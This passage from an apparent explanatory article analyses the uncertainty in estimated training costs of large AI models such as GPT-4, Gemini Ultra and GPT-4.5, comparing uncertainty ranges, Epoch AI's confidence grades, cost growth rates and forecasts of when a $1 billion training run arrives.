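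The amortized column instead uses a factor of 2 for GPU prices and 4 for TPU prices, with another factor of 1.5 for the hardware's age and depreciation rate. Varying those last two assumptions alone moved GPT-4's amortized cost between $24 million and $57 million. All results are rounded to the nearest half.

| Figure | Estimate | Factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, rental | $5.6M | 2 | $2.8M–$11M |
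| Llama 3.1 405B, rental at $2 | $62M | 2 | $31M–$124M |
| GPT-4, amortized | $40M | 3 | $13M–$120M |
| GPT-4, rental | $78M | 3 | $26M–$230M |
| GPT-4.5, rental | $390M | 3 | $130M–$1.2B |
| Gemini Ultra, amortized | $30M | 6 | $5M–$180M |
| Gemini Ultra, rental | $191M | 3.5 | $55M–$670M |

The GPT-4.5 estimate carries an uncertainty factor of 3 here, wider than the 2.3 from the simulation. A simulation includes only the uncertainties entered into it, and Epoch AI's inputs depend on having identified the right cluster. Trusting a chip count from satellite images more than the detailed leak about GPT-4 would also be odd. The wider factor happens to give the same range as multiplying the extremes.

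The AI Index's $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B is well outside the range in the table.

The ranges also show how much to trust a ranking. If the errors are independent, there is about a 59% chance that GPT-4's amortized cost was higher than Gemini Ultra's, and about an 81% chance that Gemini Ultra's rental cost was higher than GPT-4's. The 81% may be a little low, because both models' rental prices come from the same kind of source and some of the price error probably cancels in the comparison.

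Epoch AI's confidence grades, which don't cover cost, have much wider ranges than these. The "Likely" grade means a factor of 10. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical-data model trained for one week on one V100 GPU. The hardware and duration are known exactly, but the number format is not, and that alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4.

The factor of 31 for "Speculative" would give GPT-4's $78 million rental cost a range of $2.5 million to $2.4 billion. The low end is less than half the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run, which used much newer chips, so the label is useful as a warning but not as a cost range.

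Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses a different scale. It labels GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and GPT-4.5 "Low-precision" but doesn't define the range each label covers. The same list labels Grok 3 "High-precision", even though its estimate depends partly on GPT-4's compute. Other evidence could make the estimate more precise than that input, but Grok 3's training time and xAI's public statements seem too thin to do so.

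### Growth rates and levels

The growth rate of training costs is more certain than the cost of any single model. Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the costs over time, and its slope is the growth rate. If every estimate is twice as high as it should be, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. Rental costs are about twice the amortized costs on average, yet they grow at almost the same rate.

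| Method | Growth per year | 90% range | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized, with electricity | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 | 41 |
| Rental | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.1 | 36 |
| Purchase | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.0 | 40 |
| Amortized, without TPU models | 3.0 times | 2.4–3.7 | 22 |

Errors that differ from model to model also matter less, because the trend line averages over many models. If the 41 models were spread evenly over eight years and each cost had an independent uncertainty factor of 3.7, these errors would change the growth rate by only about 9% in either direction, for a range of roughly 2.2 to 2.6. The published range is wider because models released at the same time also differ in their true costs.

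Raising the assumed depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year increased the cost estimates by 30% on average. Changing the assumptions about when developers bought their chips and began training lowered the estimates by 4% or raised them by 10%. None of these changes significantly affected the growth rate of the costs.

An error that grows or shrinks over time changes the slope of the cost trend, and the TPU estimates may contain one. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of every TPU version from 2015 to 2021 at $5,000 to $5,500, while the price of Nvidia's leading GPU rose from $5,699 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. They therefore valued a TPU at about the same price as a GPU in the early years, but at only about a third of the GPU's price by the end. This lowers the estimated cost of later models trained on TPUs and makes the trend less steep.

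Excluding the TPU models raises growth from 2.4 times a year to 3.0 in the paper's table and 2.9 in its text. That increase is statistically significant, but the difference between the amortized and rental rates is not. If Google's chips did stay that cheap, 2.4 can still describe the whole industry, while the higher rate describes developers that had to buy GPUs. Removing 19 of the 41 models also changes the sample, so TPU prices may not explain the whole increase.

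Published growth rates also depend on the period and the models. Epoch AI's 2023 study of 124 systems found growth of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which it updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year. The same page puts the growth of training compute at 5 times a year and the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times. Dividing one by the other gives

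> 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

so the newer rate is about what these two trends would predict. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year for compute growth, and at the same rate of hardware improvement that would mean cost growth of 2.7 to 4.0 times.

The gap between these growth rates is small compared with the twentyfold spread in estimates of GPT-4's cost, but it compounds. After four years, costs that grow 3.5 times a year are 4.5 times as high as costs that start at the same level and grow 2.4 times a year.

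The forecast date for a $1 billion training run depends on both the growth rate and the starting cost. If costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million in March 2023, they reach $1 billion in late 2026, close to the paper's projection of early 2027. If they grow 3.0 times a year, they reach it about nine months sooner. Using GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million and the rental growth rate of 2.5 times a year moves the date to around the end of 2025. An error of a factor of 3 in GPT-4's amortized cost would shift the late 2026 date by 15 months in either direction.
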